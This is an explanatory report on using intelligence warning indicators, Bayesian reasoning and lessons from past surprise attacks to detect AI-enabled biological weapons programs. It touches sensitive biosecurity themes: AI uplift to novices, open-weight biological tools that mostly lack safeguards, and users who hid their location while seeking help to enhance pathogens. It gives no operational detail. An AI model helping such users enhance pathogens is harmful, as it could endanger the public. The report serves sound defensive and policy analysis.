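# Warning indicators for AI-enabled bioweapons programs: lessons from intelligence warning practice

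## What is a warning indicator, and what would it be watching for here?

A warning indicator is an observable event or condition that analysts identify in advance because it would suggest that a feared development is more likely. Intelligence services developed the practice during the Cold War, mostly to detect preparations for a surprise attack, but also to find hidden weapons programs. The more recent fear considered here is that a state, a group or a single person is using artificial intelligence to help build a biological weapon (a living organism or a toxin meant to sicken or kill people, animals or crops). A government watching for this will probably never see the weapon itself. It will have to judge from evidence such as purchases, publications, a defector's account or odd questions put to a chatbot whether the people concerned are working on a weapon or a vaccine.

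A disclosure from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret suspicious behavior. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, reported five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins (Kaelber, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026). People also hide their location for ordinary reasons, such as to use Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it, and some lawful research alters dangerous organisms, for instance to learn which changes a vaccine must cope with. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), Anthropic's report covered December 2025 to August 2026, and the company did not claim that these users intended harm or that an attack was imminent. The users might be five unconnected researchers or five employees of one state laboratory,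 and an official would have to decide whether to act without knowing which.

### Indicators, indications and lists

Before an army can invade its neighbour, for example, it has to bring fuel and ammunition forward, cancel leave and put up field hospitals. Analysts on the other side can write down these steps years earlier. Each step is an indicator, and the set that analysts watch for one feared development is an indicator list. If a satellite then photographs hospital tents near the border, analysts have an indication, which is an actual observation that matches an indicator. People often use "indicator" and "indication" interchangeably, which can mislead. "We have indicators of an attack" may mean that somebody has seen something, or only that somebody has drawn up a list.

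An army moves fuel and cancels leave for an exercise as well as for a war, so a single indication seldom settles whether an attack is coming. Some indications are stronger evidence than others. In January 2022, US officials drew attention to blood supplies that Russia had moved towards Ukraine, which troops need much less of on exercise than at war. Choosing and ranking indicators takes specialized skill. Analysts do it beforehand because people who wait until a crisis to decide what counts as a sign find it easy to explain away what they see.

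Warnings also differ in how much time they leave. Strategic warning comes early enough for a government to change its policy, say by raising more troops or looking for allies. Tactical warning comes when an attack is about to begin, and leaves time for little more than an alert. A biological attack may come without tactical warning, because infected people can feel well for days and a quiet release may go unnoticed until patients reach hospital. An indicator list for biological weapons is therefore useful mainly for strategic warning, when a government can still confront another state, open a criminal investigation or order vaccines.

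### A ban without inspectors

Almost every state has promised not to build these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has 189 member countries, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). It prohibits the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological weapons, as summarized in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Article I, the core of the treaty, lets a state hold even very dangerous organisms if their type and quantity make sense for protective or other peaceful purposes. Whether a flask of anthrax bacteria is lawful can therefore depend on whether it is meant for vaccine work or for a weapon.

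Nobody inspects either building. As Prior stresses, the biological weapons treaty has no independent body like the standing inspectorate in The Hague for the chemical weapons treaty. Diplomats spent the later 1990s drafting an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose defence and company secrets without giving much assurance that members were complying. Members are supposed to submit yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many submit nothing, and no official body verifies the declarations that arrive.

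Compliance and verification are again under discussion in a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which reports to the treaty's next review conference, according to CBW Events, a site that follows these meetings. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the group's tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva. The Brussels Times reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the group that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance and has no permanent body to assess new science. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that any new measures must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and to military equipment and supplies. That range also makes warning harder, because a program aimed at wheat may not leave the same traces as one aimed at people.

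In much of the nuclear and chemical fields, inspectors have access, and their findings can strengthen a suspicion or end it. Biology has no inspectors, so a government using an indicator list may never have more to go on than the indications and whatever spies can add to them.

Inspectors would have a hard time anyway because of dual use, meaning that the same work, equipment or knowledge can serve both peaceful and weapons purposes. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". A plant that grows bacteria in steel tanks may be making vaccines, enzymes for washing powder or a weapon, and it can look the same from outside in each case. A nuclear weapons program needs uranium or plutonium, which usually come from large, distinctive facilities. A biological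 program can start with tiny quantities in ordinary premises, because microbes multiply by themselves.

Tight security and secrecy do not distinguish a weapons program from legitimate work either. Public health laboratories keep dangerous germs under heavy security, drug companies guard their methods, and several armies run lawful defensive programs that study the agents they fear. The Soviet Union exploited this resemblance by hiding much of its weapons program within Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. A weapons laboratory differs from a legitimate one largely in what its staff intend to do, which cannot be seen in satellite images.

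### Two kinds of AI model

General-purpose AI models and specialised biological AI tools are both relevant here, but they are rather different, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats them separately.

General-purpose language models, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on almost any subject. The worry about them is largely about the advice they could give. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the science for the second *International AI Safety Report*, with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies. They find that these systems can explain laboratory procedures, help work out why one failed, and supply some tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully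 convey.

Specialised biological models learn from data such as gene and protein sequences. Scientists use them to predict the structure of molecules or to design new ones, often for medicines. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used such a model to generate a significantly modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people.

The distinction between the two is fading. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using other software) can now operate the biological tools, so a user can ask in plain English for work that used to require a specialist. For warning purposes, it still matters which kind of model somebody uses and where it runs. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can look for suspicious requests, which is how Anthropic could report its five cases. But most biological tools and some language models are open-weight,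 meaning that anyone can download them and run them privately, without any company seeing the requests. Most biological tools also lack safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any.

### A program or a technology

An indicator list for this subject could concern a state program, a small group or individual, or the technology itself.

A state program is the traditional target of intelligence warning. It has a budget, staff, premises and a chain of command, and it lasts for years, so even a well-disguised one gives an intelligence service many places to look. A state also already has trained scientists. AI might speed up their work, but they would not necessarily need it.

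A small group or a lone person gives analysts far less to observe. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, and the police grasped the extent of its weapons work only after its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, but the FBI did not name the man it held responsible until 2008, and outside scientists have questioned how much the laboratory evidence proved. The man was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, with the expertise and a lawful reason to handle the bacteria. Much of the current alarm about AI is about people who have neither. Bengio and colleagues are concerned that AI may lower the barrier of expertise for them.

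A technology indicator is a sign of what AI or biotechnology can now do, and so of what anyone could attempt with it. Such an indicator would pick up the computer-generated virus, as well as the precautions of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A program indicator is a sign that a particular state, group or person is working on a weapon. Anthropic's five users would fall in this category, if they count as a warning sign at all.

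Evidence of growing capability is easy to confuse with an indication of a weapons program. When a model outscores virologists on a test, the result suggests that more people could try to make a bioweapon. But the score is the same for every user of the model, nearly all of whom have no interest in weapons, so it gives no reason to suspect any one of them. A program indication points to a particular actor, and it may have nothing to do with new technology, since a state could violate the Biological Weapons Convention using methods available in 1975.

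Technology indicators affect how analysts interpret program indicators. If one competent person becomes able to do a task that once took a team of specialists, analysts can no longer dismiss a suspicious report just because the suspects lack such a team. More people then warrant concern, even though the advance in technology is not evidence against any of them. Evidence about technology is also much easier to get than evidence about programs. AI companies publish test results with their new models, while people who build illegal weapons hide their work, so a list that outsiders compile from public material will tend to have many technology indicators and few program indicators.

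### The official view in 2026

In an October 2026 speech, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, ranked biological weapons in terrorist hands, possibly made from entirely new pathogens, as the most worrying potential misuse of AI, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he said this had not yet happened, but worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain a capability uplift if governments failed to set effective guardrails. (Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources available to them.) MI5 now hosts an AI Threat Assessment Centre to study such risks. Bengio and colleagues find that AI systems match or beat experts on many tests of relevant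 knowledge, but they see substantial uncertainty about the effect on real danger, because a would-be weapon maker must still obtain equipment and controlled materials and then carry out difficult work by hand. Experts disagree about how far those obstacles would hold back a novice, and about whether AI mainly helps novices or mainly speeds up people who already have the training. The review's evidence stops before December 2025, so it leaves out a year of stronger models and is more likely to understate than overstate what AI knows. The doubts about practical work are harder to resolve, because researchers who test uplift risk breaking national security laws or the Convention itself, so they often measure harmless substitute tasks, and because much of the information about what states are doing with AI is classified.

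## How do warning analysts build an indicator list?

Much of what the public knows about indicator lists comes from Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who spent about thirty years on warning. In her short 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*, she traces the practice to the Soviet threats of the late 1940s, particularly the blockade of Berlin. North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950 caught the American intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Within weeks the agencies formed a joint group, soon named the Watch Committee, which met at least once a week to judge whether a hostile state was preparing to attack. A full-time staff, the National Indications Center, did the committee's research. The government closed the committee in 1975.

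Grabo worked for the committee throughout its 25 years. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued the first volume of her handbook as a classified textbook in 1972, and a condensed version, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), became public thirty years later. In it, she describes the handbook as the first and perhaps still the only attempt by an intelligence analyst to set down what the trade had learned about warning. She advocates the method, though, and her evidence for how well it worked is not always consistent. In the introduction she credits analysts who used it with forecasting the North Korean attack, but in a later chapter she writes that the United States was not even alert to the possibility.

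### From an imagined attack to a list

Grabo implies that analysts start from a course of action they fear, such as an invasion of a neighbouring country, and then ask what the adversary would have to do first. Logic and history give them a minimum list, since any army must stock supplies, move or alert its troops and issue an order before it attacks. The adversary's own doctrine and laws add detail, because officers mostly do what they were trained to do. For instance, if the law lets an army hold reservists for three months in peacetime and the army holds them for longer, the government may have passed secret wartime decrees.

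The country's behavior in its last real crisis is just as valuable, but analysts seldom have a recent crisis to study. Grabo prefers crises that ended in an attack, because analysts then know that the activity they saw was preparation for war and not a bluff. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, American agencies used what they had observed to refine their indicator lists for the Soviet Union.

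Analysts then turn each step into something a diplomat, a spy or a satellite could detect. "Mobilization of manpower" is too vague to look for, so they may divide it into a dozen or more specific actions. Grabo would keep an item even if collectors will probably miss it, since they sometimes get lucky.

Early lists also sorted the items by how long before an attack they should appear, but the agencies stopped doing this because the timing varied so much. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, whereas the Soviet Union prepared its 1956 intervention in Hungary in a few days. The agencies also removed some very slow preparations from the lists, such as the start of a large submarine-building program, because they might have no bearing on any particular war. That is sensible when the threat is an invasion, but slow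 preparation over many years may be most of what analysts can see of a hidden weapons program.

Grabo's favourite tool for handling incoming reports is a chronology, a running record of every odd event, rumour and confirmed fact. She puts each item under the date it happened, not the date the report arrived, so that analysts can see which events coincided. In 1962 the American analysts who followed the Soviet Union and Berlin worked largely apart from those who followed Latin America. It became clear only after the Cuban missile crisis that the Soviet Union had probably timed an extraordinary military alert that September to coincide with the arrival of its first strategic missiles in Cuba.

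Analysts then have to compare what they see with normal activity. Grabo judges an indicator by how rare the action is in peacetime, including during crises that did not lead to war. Some actions, such as a full national mobilization or the release of nuclear weapons to field commanders, practically never happen except before a war, so she objects to the saying that all indicators are ambiguous. But she thinks analysts know less about what is normal than they suppose. She estimates that things are normal about 95 percent of the time, so an analyst with no current information could report "normal" every day and nearly always be right. In 1962 the Soviet Union prepared thousands of troops and whole missile regiments for Cuba without a rumour reaching the West, and American analysts noticed only when the ships were at sea.

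Finally, analysts judge all the evidence together, and Grabo suggests five questions to guide them. Are the leaders committed to the goal? Could force achieve it? Do they have enough force, or are they building it up? Have their other options run out? Is the risk tolerable? If the answer to all five is a firm yes, an attack is likely. She answers yes to all five for Czechoslovakia in 1968. For the Soviet border dispute with China in 1969, she gives a firm yes only to the first, and no full-scale war followed. The questions do not work for Cuba, where she can explain the Soviet decision only as a gross miscalculation. Analysts who expect an adversary to be rational will miss some of the most dangerous decisions.

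### Why the number of ticks means little

Grabo writes that ticking off items on an indicator list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a major war may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and collectors will see only a fraction of those, so a low count does not show that the adversary is peaceful. A high count can also mislead, because it may consist of many weak signs. She compares indications to testimony in a trial, where a great deal of evidence can still fail to convince a jury.

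Analysts also need to interpret blank items on a checklist carefully, because a blank can mean either that they looked for a sign and did not find it or that nobody was in a position to see it. A field report of "troop movements, negative" is useful only to a reader who knows which parts of the country the collector covered.

According to Grabo, collectors in the field kept the finished list in the safe, and analysts at headquarters seldom consulted it. She thought compiling the list might be the most useful part, because it forced people to study in detail how the adversary would go to war.

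### Capability and intention

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends to do. Grabo accepts the rule for a commander in the field, who must prepare for anything the opposing force could do. She rejects it for governments, partly because they will ask about intentions anyway and partly because capability is harder to measure than the rule implies. For example, American analysts considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces in the 1950s, and most estimates of the Chinese forces gathering in Manchuria in 1950 were probably no more than half the true figure.

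She goes further and argues that a large, sudden build-up of forces is often the best single piece of evidence of intention. Calling up half a million reservists is expensive and disruptive, and leaders who only want to bluff can do so with less expense and disruption. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could tell from the build-up across the Channel that an invasion was coming, without having read the Allied plans.

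This argument works well for armies because their preparations are expensive and have few innocent uses. In biology, capability is much weaker evidence of intention, because the equipment also has civilian uses and most states could easily afford it. AI would weaken that evidence further by making capability cheaper to acquire, since a state or group that has spent little on a capability has not shown much commitment to using it.

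### Grades and rival explanations

Later practitioners often grade each indicator instead of ticking it, commonly on a five-step colour scale from negligible to serious concern. Analysts review the grades every month or quarter to make trends visible. A single status level can also sum up a whole situation. American and South Korean forces use a scale called Watchcon for their intelligence watch on North Korea, and they raised it from 3 to 2 (a lower number means greater concern) after the North's nuclear test in May 2009. Grades make changes easy to notice, but they do not help much if the indicator is a poor one.

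Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, two former CIA officers, describe a way to test indicators in their handbook of structured analytic techniques. Analysts list the rival hypotheses, for example that an army is about to attack, is holding an exercise or is bluffing, and rate how likely each indicator would be under each one. An indicator that is likely under all of them doesn't help tell them apart, so the analysts should discard it or make it more specific. For example, fuel moving towards a border is about as likely in an exercise as in an attack, but blood supplies moving there are much more likely in an attack.

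The approach has spread beyond intelligence. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019), a professional body for insurance actuaries, rank indicators by how specifically they point to one future. They also rank indicators separately by lead time. More than six months permits a planned response, while one to three months permits only a quick one. The slides also recommend combining several mildly diagnostic indicators to "triangulate", which is reasonable only if the indicators are independent.

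Some evidence suggests that structured comparison helps. A note in Grabo's book cites a 2000 experiment in which Robert Folker had analysts work through two well-documented past scenarios, and familiarity with such methods gave analysts an advantage. Past cases are an easier test than live ones, however. Grabo warns that retrospective studies in general may leave out much of the false and irrelevant material that analysts had to sort through at the time.

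### How far should one sign change a forecast?

Heuer and Pherson's test becomes a calculation once analysts replace "likely" and "unlikely" with numbers. A sign's diagnostic value is how many times more often it appears when the threat is real than when it is not. The base rate is how common the threat is, which sets the odds before analysts see any sign. Using Bayes' theorem, they multiply those odds by the sign's diagnostic value to get the odds after seeing it.

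In a military example with invented numbers, a country attacks its neighbour in one month in every hundred, so the base rate is 1 percent and the odds are 1 to 99. Its army cancels leave before 80 percent of attacks, but also in 20 percent of quiet months. The diagnostic value of cancelled leave is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Seeing it multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 99, which raises the chance of an attack from 1 percent to about 4 percent.

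That figure is low, even though the sign precedes four attacks in five, because quiet months are much more common and produce most of the sightings. In 1,000 months there would be 10 attacks and 990 quiet months. Analysts would see leave cancelled before 8 of the attacks and in 198 of the quiet months, so only 8 of the 206 sightings would come before an attack.

Now suppose that analysts can also watch for the army setting up its wartime command. The army hides this well, so analysts detect it before only 5 percent of attacks, but they also get such a report in only 0.1 percent of quiet months. The diagnostic value is 50, so a report raises the odds of an attack to 50 to 99, a chance of about 34 percent. An analyst who ranked signs by how often they were detected before attacks would put this one far below cancelled leave, but a single report of it should cause much more concern.

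If analysts do not see a wartime command, the chance of an attack falls only from 1 percent to about 0.95 percent. If they see that the army has not cancelled leave, it falls to about 0.25 percent. A list therefore benefits from including common signs, which are reassuring when missing, as well as rare ones that are alarming when they appear.

Now suppose analysts see three signs, each with a diagnostic value of 4, such as cancelled leave, fuel moving forward and extra radio traffic. If the signs are independent, meaning that seeing one does not make the others more likely, either within quiet months or within months before an attack, their values multiply to 64. The odds become 64 to 99, and the chance of an attack is about 39 percent. But a single alert order may produce all three signs every time, for exercises and attacks alike. In that case the second and third signs add nothing, and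 the chance is still about 4 percent, even though analysts have ticked three items on the list. Grabo describes the same problem in ordinary reporting and calls it "false confirmation", in which several sources seem to agree but all got their information from one place.

The base rate matters as much as the sign. If a political crisis had already raised the chance of an attack to 10 percent, the cancellation of leave would by itself raise it to about 31 percent. This fits Grabo's observation that analysts will treat a partial mobilization as an exercise when times are calm but as a grave matter during a crisis. She thinks the habit is partly psychological, but that history also supports it, because few wars begin without some political deterioration.

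A government needs more than a probability to decide what to do. Few governments would ignore a 34 percent chance of invasion, even though an attack is still less likely than not. In her monograph, Grabo argues that even a low probability calls for action if the danger is severe enough, and gives the example of weak evidence that terrorists have a nuclear weapon in an American city.

She is lukewarm about using the theorem itself. She thinks its main benefit is that it makes analysts consider every item, including those that contradict their opinion. She also cites university experiments in which people who relied on intuition raised their estimates too little as evidence came in. When researchers later applied the theorem to the evidence from 1950, the odds of a major Chinese intervention in Korea reached 3 to 1 in favour by mid-November, shortly before the Chinese offensive. For Cuba, the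 odds were more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in mid-September 1962 and about even in early October, a week before their discovery. But the inputs are still opinions, and analysts who dislike the result can adjust their estimates until it matches what they already felt.

### Which assumptions are weak for biological weapons?

By "warning intelligence", Grabo mainly means warning of military action by a foreign power. In *Warning Intelligence* she treats terrorism and cheating on arms control agreements as specialised problems, best left mostly to experts on those subjects, and she suggests that terrorism may be the hardest of all to warn about. Applying her method to a secret biological weapons program therefore extends it beyond the purpose she designed it for.

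The method depends on analysts knowing the adversary's likely course of action. They often know this about armies, because armies train in a set way and leave manuals, laws and past campaigns to study. Analysts can still reason about some of what a state weapons program would need, but a lone person has no doctrine to study. If AI also changes which tasks require specialists, analysts using a list based on older programs may look for people a new program does not need.

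In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) studied the warning literature and consulted practitioners, and found that the field still lacks agreed definitions and an underlying theory. He proposes separating "exploratory" warning, which tries to understand a changing range of threats, from "transition" warning, which follows a specific threat closely. Indicator lists suit transition warning, but governments are still doing a good deal of exploratory warning on AI and biology.

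The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen cases of surprise since 1939, recommends warning indicators, with regular reassessment, for sudden hostile acts by a single actor. For gradual, widespread changes such as technological revolutions, it advises analysts to seek outside opinions and new kinds of data, because the usual intelligence sources help least with these changes. A secret weapons program has a single actor behind it, but the spread of AI is a gradual, widespread change.

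Another assumption is that there are enough past cases to learn from. Real figures like the 80 and 20 percent above would have to come from many attacks and many quiet months. Grabo points out that even for wars, analysts have nothing like the records that weather forecasters use, and each case is partly unique. There are far fewer cases involving biological weapons. Historians count at most about two dozen states that had, or may have had, a program since the First World War, and that count omits any program that stayed completely hidden. For terrorists using AI, there is no case yet, according to MI5. Analysts can still estimate diagnostic values for such threats, but these will be informed guesses, and stating them as precise percentages would hide that.

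The method also needs a stable picture of normal activity, and this may be its weakest point in biology. Satellites can photograph the same barracks for years, so a change in routine stands out. Legitimate biological research and researchers' use of AI keep changing, so behaviour that was rare last year may be ordinary now. To calculate the diagnostic value of the behaviour in Anthropic's five cases, an official would need to know both how often weapon makers hide their location and ask for similar help and how often harmless researchers do. The share of AI users who are building a biological weapon must also be far below the 1 percent base rate in the military example, so even a sign as strong as the wartime command would point mostly to innocent people.

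## What did inquiries into surprise attacks find wrong with the warnings?

Grabo describes how analysts should warn, but much of the public evidence on how they have warned in practice comes from inquiries into successful surprise attacks. Investigators have studied four attacks especially closely: Pearl Harbor, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In each case, someone in the victim's government had seen signs of the attack beforehand.

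### Pearl Harbor, 1941

When Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) drew on the 39 volumes that a congressional committee had published about the attack. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her conclusion that the United States had never before had so complete a picture of an enemy.

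She explained the failure by distinguishing signals, which point to the real danger, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading material around them. For example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu exactly where American warships lay in the harbour, but it also asked for reports on ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. After the attack, it was clear that the Honolulu request was the signal.

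Before Pearl Harbor, Washington expected war with Japan. On 27 November 1941 the navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines, the Thai or Malay peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets. Japan attacked the first two on the day the war began and Borneo about a week later, but none of the last-minute estimates mentioned Hawaii. No person or agency had all the signals at once. Officials also guarded the decoded messages so closely that only a few people saw them, briefly, and each assumed the others had interpreted them the same way.

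An official report quoted in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* blamed a lack of imagination and found that somebody should have recognised the harbour as a likely target. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling worried more about a "poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on a few familiar dangers, than about unskilled reading of indicators.

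### The 1973 Arab-Israeli war

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israeli military intelligence had received many warnings and could see both armies massing. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's state inquiry, put much of the blame on a belief, which officers called "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israel's main airfields from the air and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Analysts therefore took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise and the Syrian one for a defensive measure. The day before the attack, they still rated the probability of war as "low" or "lower than low".

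The army had also made itself dependent on those analysts. It based its defence plans on a promise by the director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Ze'ira, to give enough notice of an all-out war to call up the reserves in good order. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Ze'ira warned at about 4.30 a.m. on the day the war began that the attack would come at 6 p.m., but it came at about 2 p.m. The commission recommended removing Ze'ira, his head of research and the chief of staff. It found that the defence minister had behaved reasonably, given the advice he received.

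American agencies reached the same wrong conclusion. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) describes a mid-September CIA report that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint operation and would move their forces under cover of training. A report of 29 September set out a Syrian plan for an assault by at least four divisions on an 80-kilometre front. In May, an American estimate had explained that Egypt might start a war it expected to lose in order to force the great powers to intervene. Yet the committee that Grabo served called major hostilities unlikely in the agencies' joint watch report of 4 October.

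That December, the American post-mortem described the evidence as "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" but the conclusions as plainly wrong. Penney adds that American analysts tended to assume Israel would know if anyone was about to attack it. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, the Israelis had begun to doubt their own view and had asked the Americans for guidance, but received none. Agreement between the two services therefore provided much less reassurance than two independent opinions would have.

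### 11 September 2001

Before 11 September 2001, most American warnings concerned al-Qaeda as an organisation rather than a particular plot. By 6 August, the president's daily intelligence briefings had included 36 items that year on al-Qaeda or its leader, Osama bin Laden. The last was about bin Laden's determination to attack inside the United States.

Other officials had more specific information about individual cases, but nobody connected the cases in time. The CIA had known since early 2000 that a suspected al-Qaeda member held an American visa, but it did not have him put on a watchlist until late August 2001, when he was already in the country. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August the authorities in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little flying experience and had paid for training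 on a jumbo-jet simulator.

The 9/11 Commission, an independent panel that reported in 2004, blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It concluded that the warning methods intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor, including indicator lists, "were not really tried" against al-Qaeda. It found that the CIA's counterterrorism centre had not worked out what signs, such as terrorists' interest in flying large jets, might precede an attack using hijacked aircraft as weapons.

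### 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, some 5,500 attackers crossed from Gaza into Israel through 114 breaches in the border fence, according to army findings in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. They killed about 1,200 people. Israeli military intelligence had obtained the attack plan in 2022 and called it "Jericho Wall". An inquiry by Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, found that Israel had learned of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018 but had not considered it a realistic threat (Michigan Public, 2025).

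Some people took the plan seriously. In July 2022 the head of the army's operations division ordered preparations based on it, but Ynet reports that nothing followed. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, emailed senior intelligence officers to warn that Hamas had practised the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to IDA, an American defence research institute.

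*Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that the army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, blamed a gross underestimate of what Hamas could do. Israel365 News reports that intelligence officers had thought the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar was a pragmatist who would rely on rockets, and that they disregarded five unusual signs on the night before the attack. Word of the developments reached the offices of the prime minister and the defence minister that night, but their military secretaries did not wake them.

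Roni Numa, a retired general who led a review of how the army handled the plan, blamed reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* notes that his panel's mandate did not include politicians. Yonatan's *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (2026) reports that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack because politicians disagreed about who should appoint it. Critics quoted in Helm's *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026) fear that the delay will lead to lost evidence and muddled testimony. The account of the 2023 attack is therefore more provisional than those of the other attacks.

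### The same faults in different places

In both Israeli cases, a settled belief let analysts explain away each new sign rather than ignore it. American analysts in 1973 repeatedly discussed the possibility of war, and Israel's head of research told the Agranat Commission that he had been willing to re-examine the conception from time to time. But the commission found that his department's assessments had never departed from it. The belief was reasonable at first, since Egypt really was weaker in the air, but it became dangerous because analysts kept using it after it was out of date.

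Israeli officers had decades to study the intelligence failure of 1973, but *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) finds groupthink and contempt for the enemy again in 2023. The mistaken beliefs were now about Hamas rather than Egypt, and the people who held them presumably did not see that they were repeating the same mistake.

Scattered information was a major problem in 1941 and 2001. Israel had the opposite problem in 1973, when it had come close to bringing everything together in one office. Only one body assessed intelligence for the government, and the Agranat Commission blamed this arrangement because leaders never heard a competing view. Both arrangements have drawbacks, and inquiries tend to notice the drawbacks of the one in place before the most recent attack.

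Earlier alarms had made people harder to alert. American forces had gone on alert three times in 1941 before December. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had threatened war repeatedly for two years before he started one. In the early summer of 2001, American forces in the Persian Gulf went to their highest level of alert and warships left port in Bahrain, but no attack came. In May 1973, Israel's chief of staff thought war more likely than his intelligence officers did. When it did not come, he lost so much credibility that he could not argue effectively against them in October.

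Some warnings, such as the Israeli order of July 2022, reached the right people and still had little effect. Before the 1973 war, Israeli leaders were also reluctant to mobilise because mobilising would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. Proctor, whose study of the warning literature treats "explicit" warning as a separate function, argues that somebody must deliver a warning persuasively to the people with authority to act. But even a persuasive warning does not remove the harm and risk that can come from acting on it.

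### Would better lists have helped?

The 9/11 Commission broadly faulted the warning effort before the 2001 attacks because nobody had made a proper list of warning indicators. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* makes a similar case from experience inside American intelligence. Like Grabo, Batchelder would have analysts trace the steps an attack requires, then forecast from the adversary's observed behaviour.

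Everyone had seen the Egyptian troops in 1973, but Israeli analysts thought the deployment resembled past exercises. The Agranat Commission found that the deployments were unprecedented in size and in how they faced the front. A list of indicators might have helped here too, because analysts applying Heuer and Pherson's test would have looked for those differences.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) doubted that such improvements could do much. He argued that the evidence before an attack is ambiguous, that reforms decay as the memory of the disaster fades, and that busy leaders often dismiss correct warnings. He attributed the worst failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, not to analysts missing relevant facts. Adding a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case creates new problems, because people learn to discount a routine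 dissenter and no government can respond to every worst case.

One of his footnotes lists reforms that the historian Avi Shlaim discussed for Israel after 1973, including a central assessment unit and a stronger civilian service, alongside their American counterparts. The United States already had those institutions, yet the 1973 war surprised it too. About ten years earlier, the CIA's reviewer of Wohlstetter's book had been confident that reforms after the Second World War had substantially eliminated many of the weaknesses she described.

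This shows that reorganisation is no guarantee against surprise. Surprise is "inevitable" in the sense that some attacks will almost certainly succeed over a long enough period. That does not mean that any particular attack was bound to succeed, or that better methods could not make surprise rarer.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, tested the pessimistic view by comparing failures with successes. He argues that the United States lacked precise information about the attack on Pearl Harbor, whereas the usual account is that it had enough and misread it. Six months later, navy codebreakers worked out that Japan was about to attack Midway Island, the admirals believed them, and the fleet won the battle. In 1993, the authorities stopped a plot to bomb New York landmarks because they had specific information and took it seriously. Dahl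 also compiled a list of unsuccessful plots against American targets from 1987 to 2012. He concludes that prevention depends on precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it, much more than on imagination or piecing together scattered clues.

Dahl's comparison is valuable because most studies in the field look only at failures. But in both of his main success stories, leaders were receptive soon after a similar attack. Midway came six months after Pearl Harbor, and the New York plot came a few months after the first bombing of the World Trade Center. Leaders' receptiveness is also hard to judge except by whether they acted, so that half of the theory is difficult to test. In a review for Air University Press, Herman Reinhold finds the shorter case studies cursory and objects that Dahl examines the 1973 war only from the American side.

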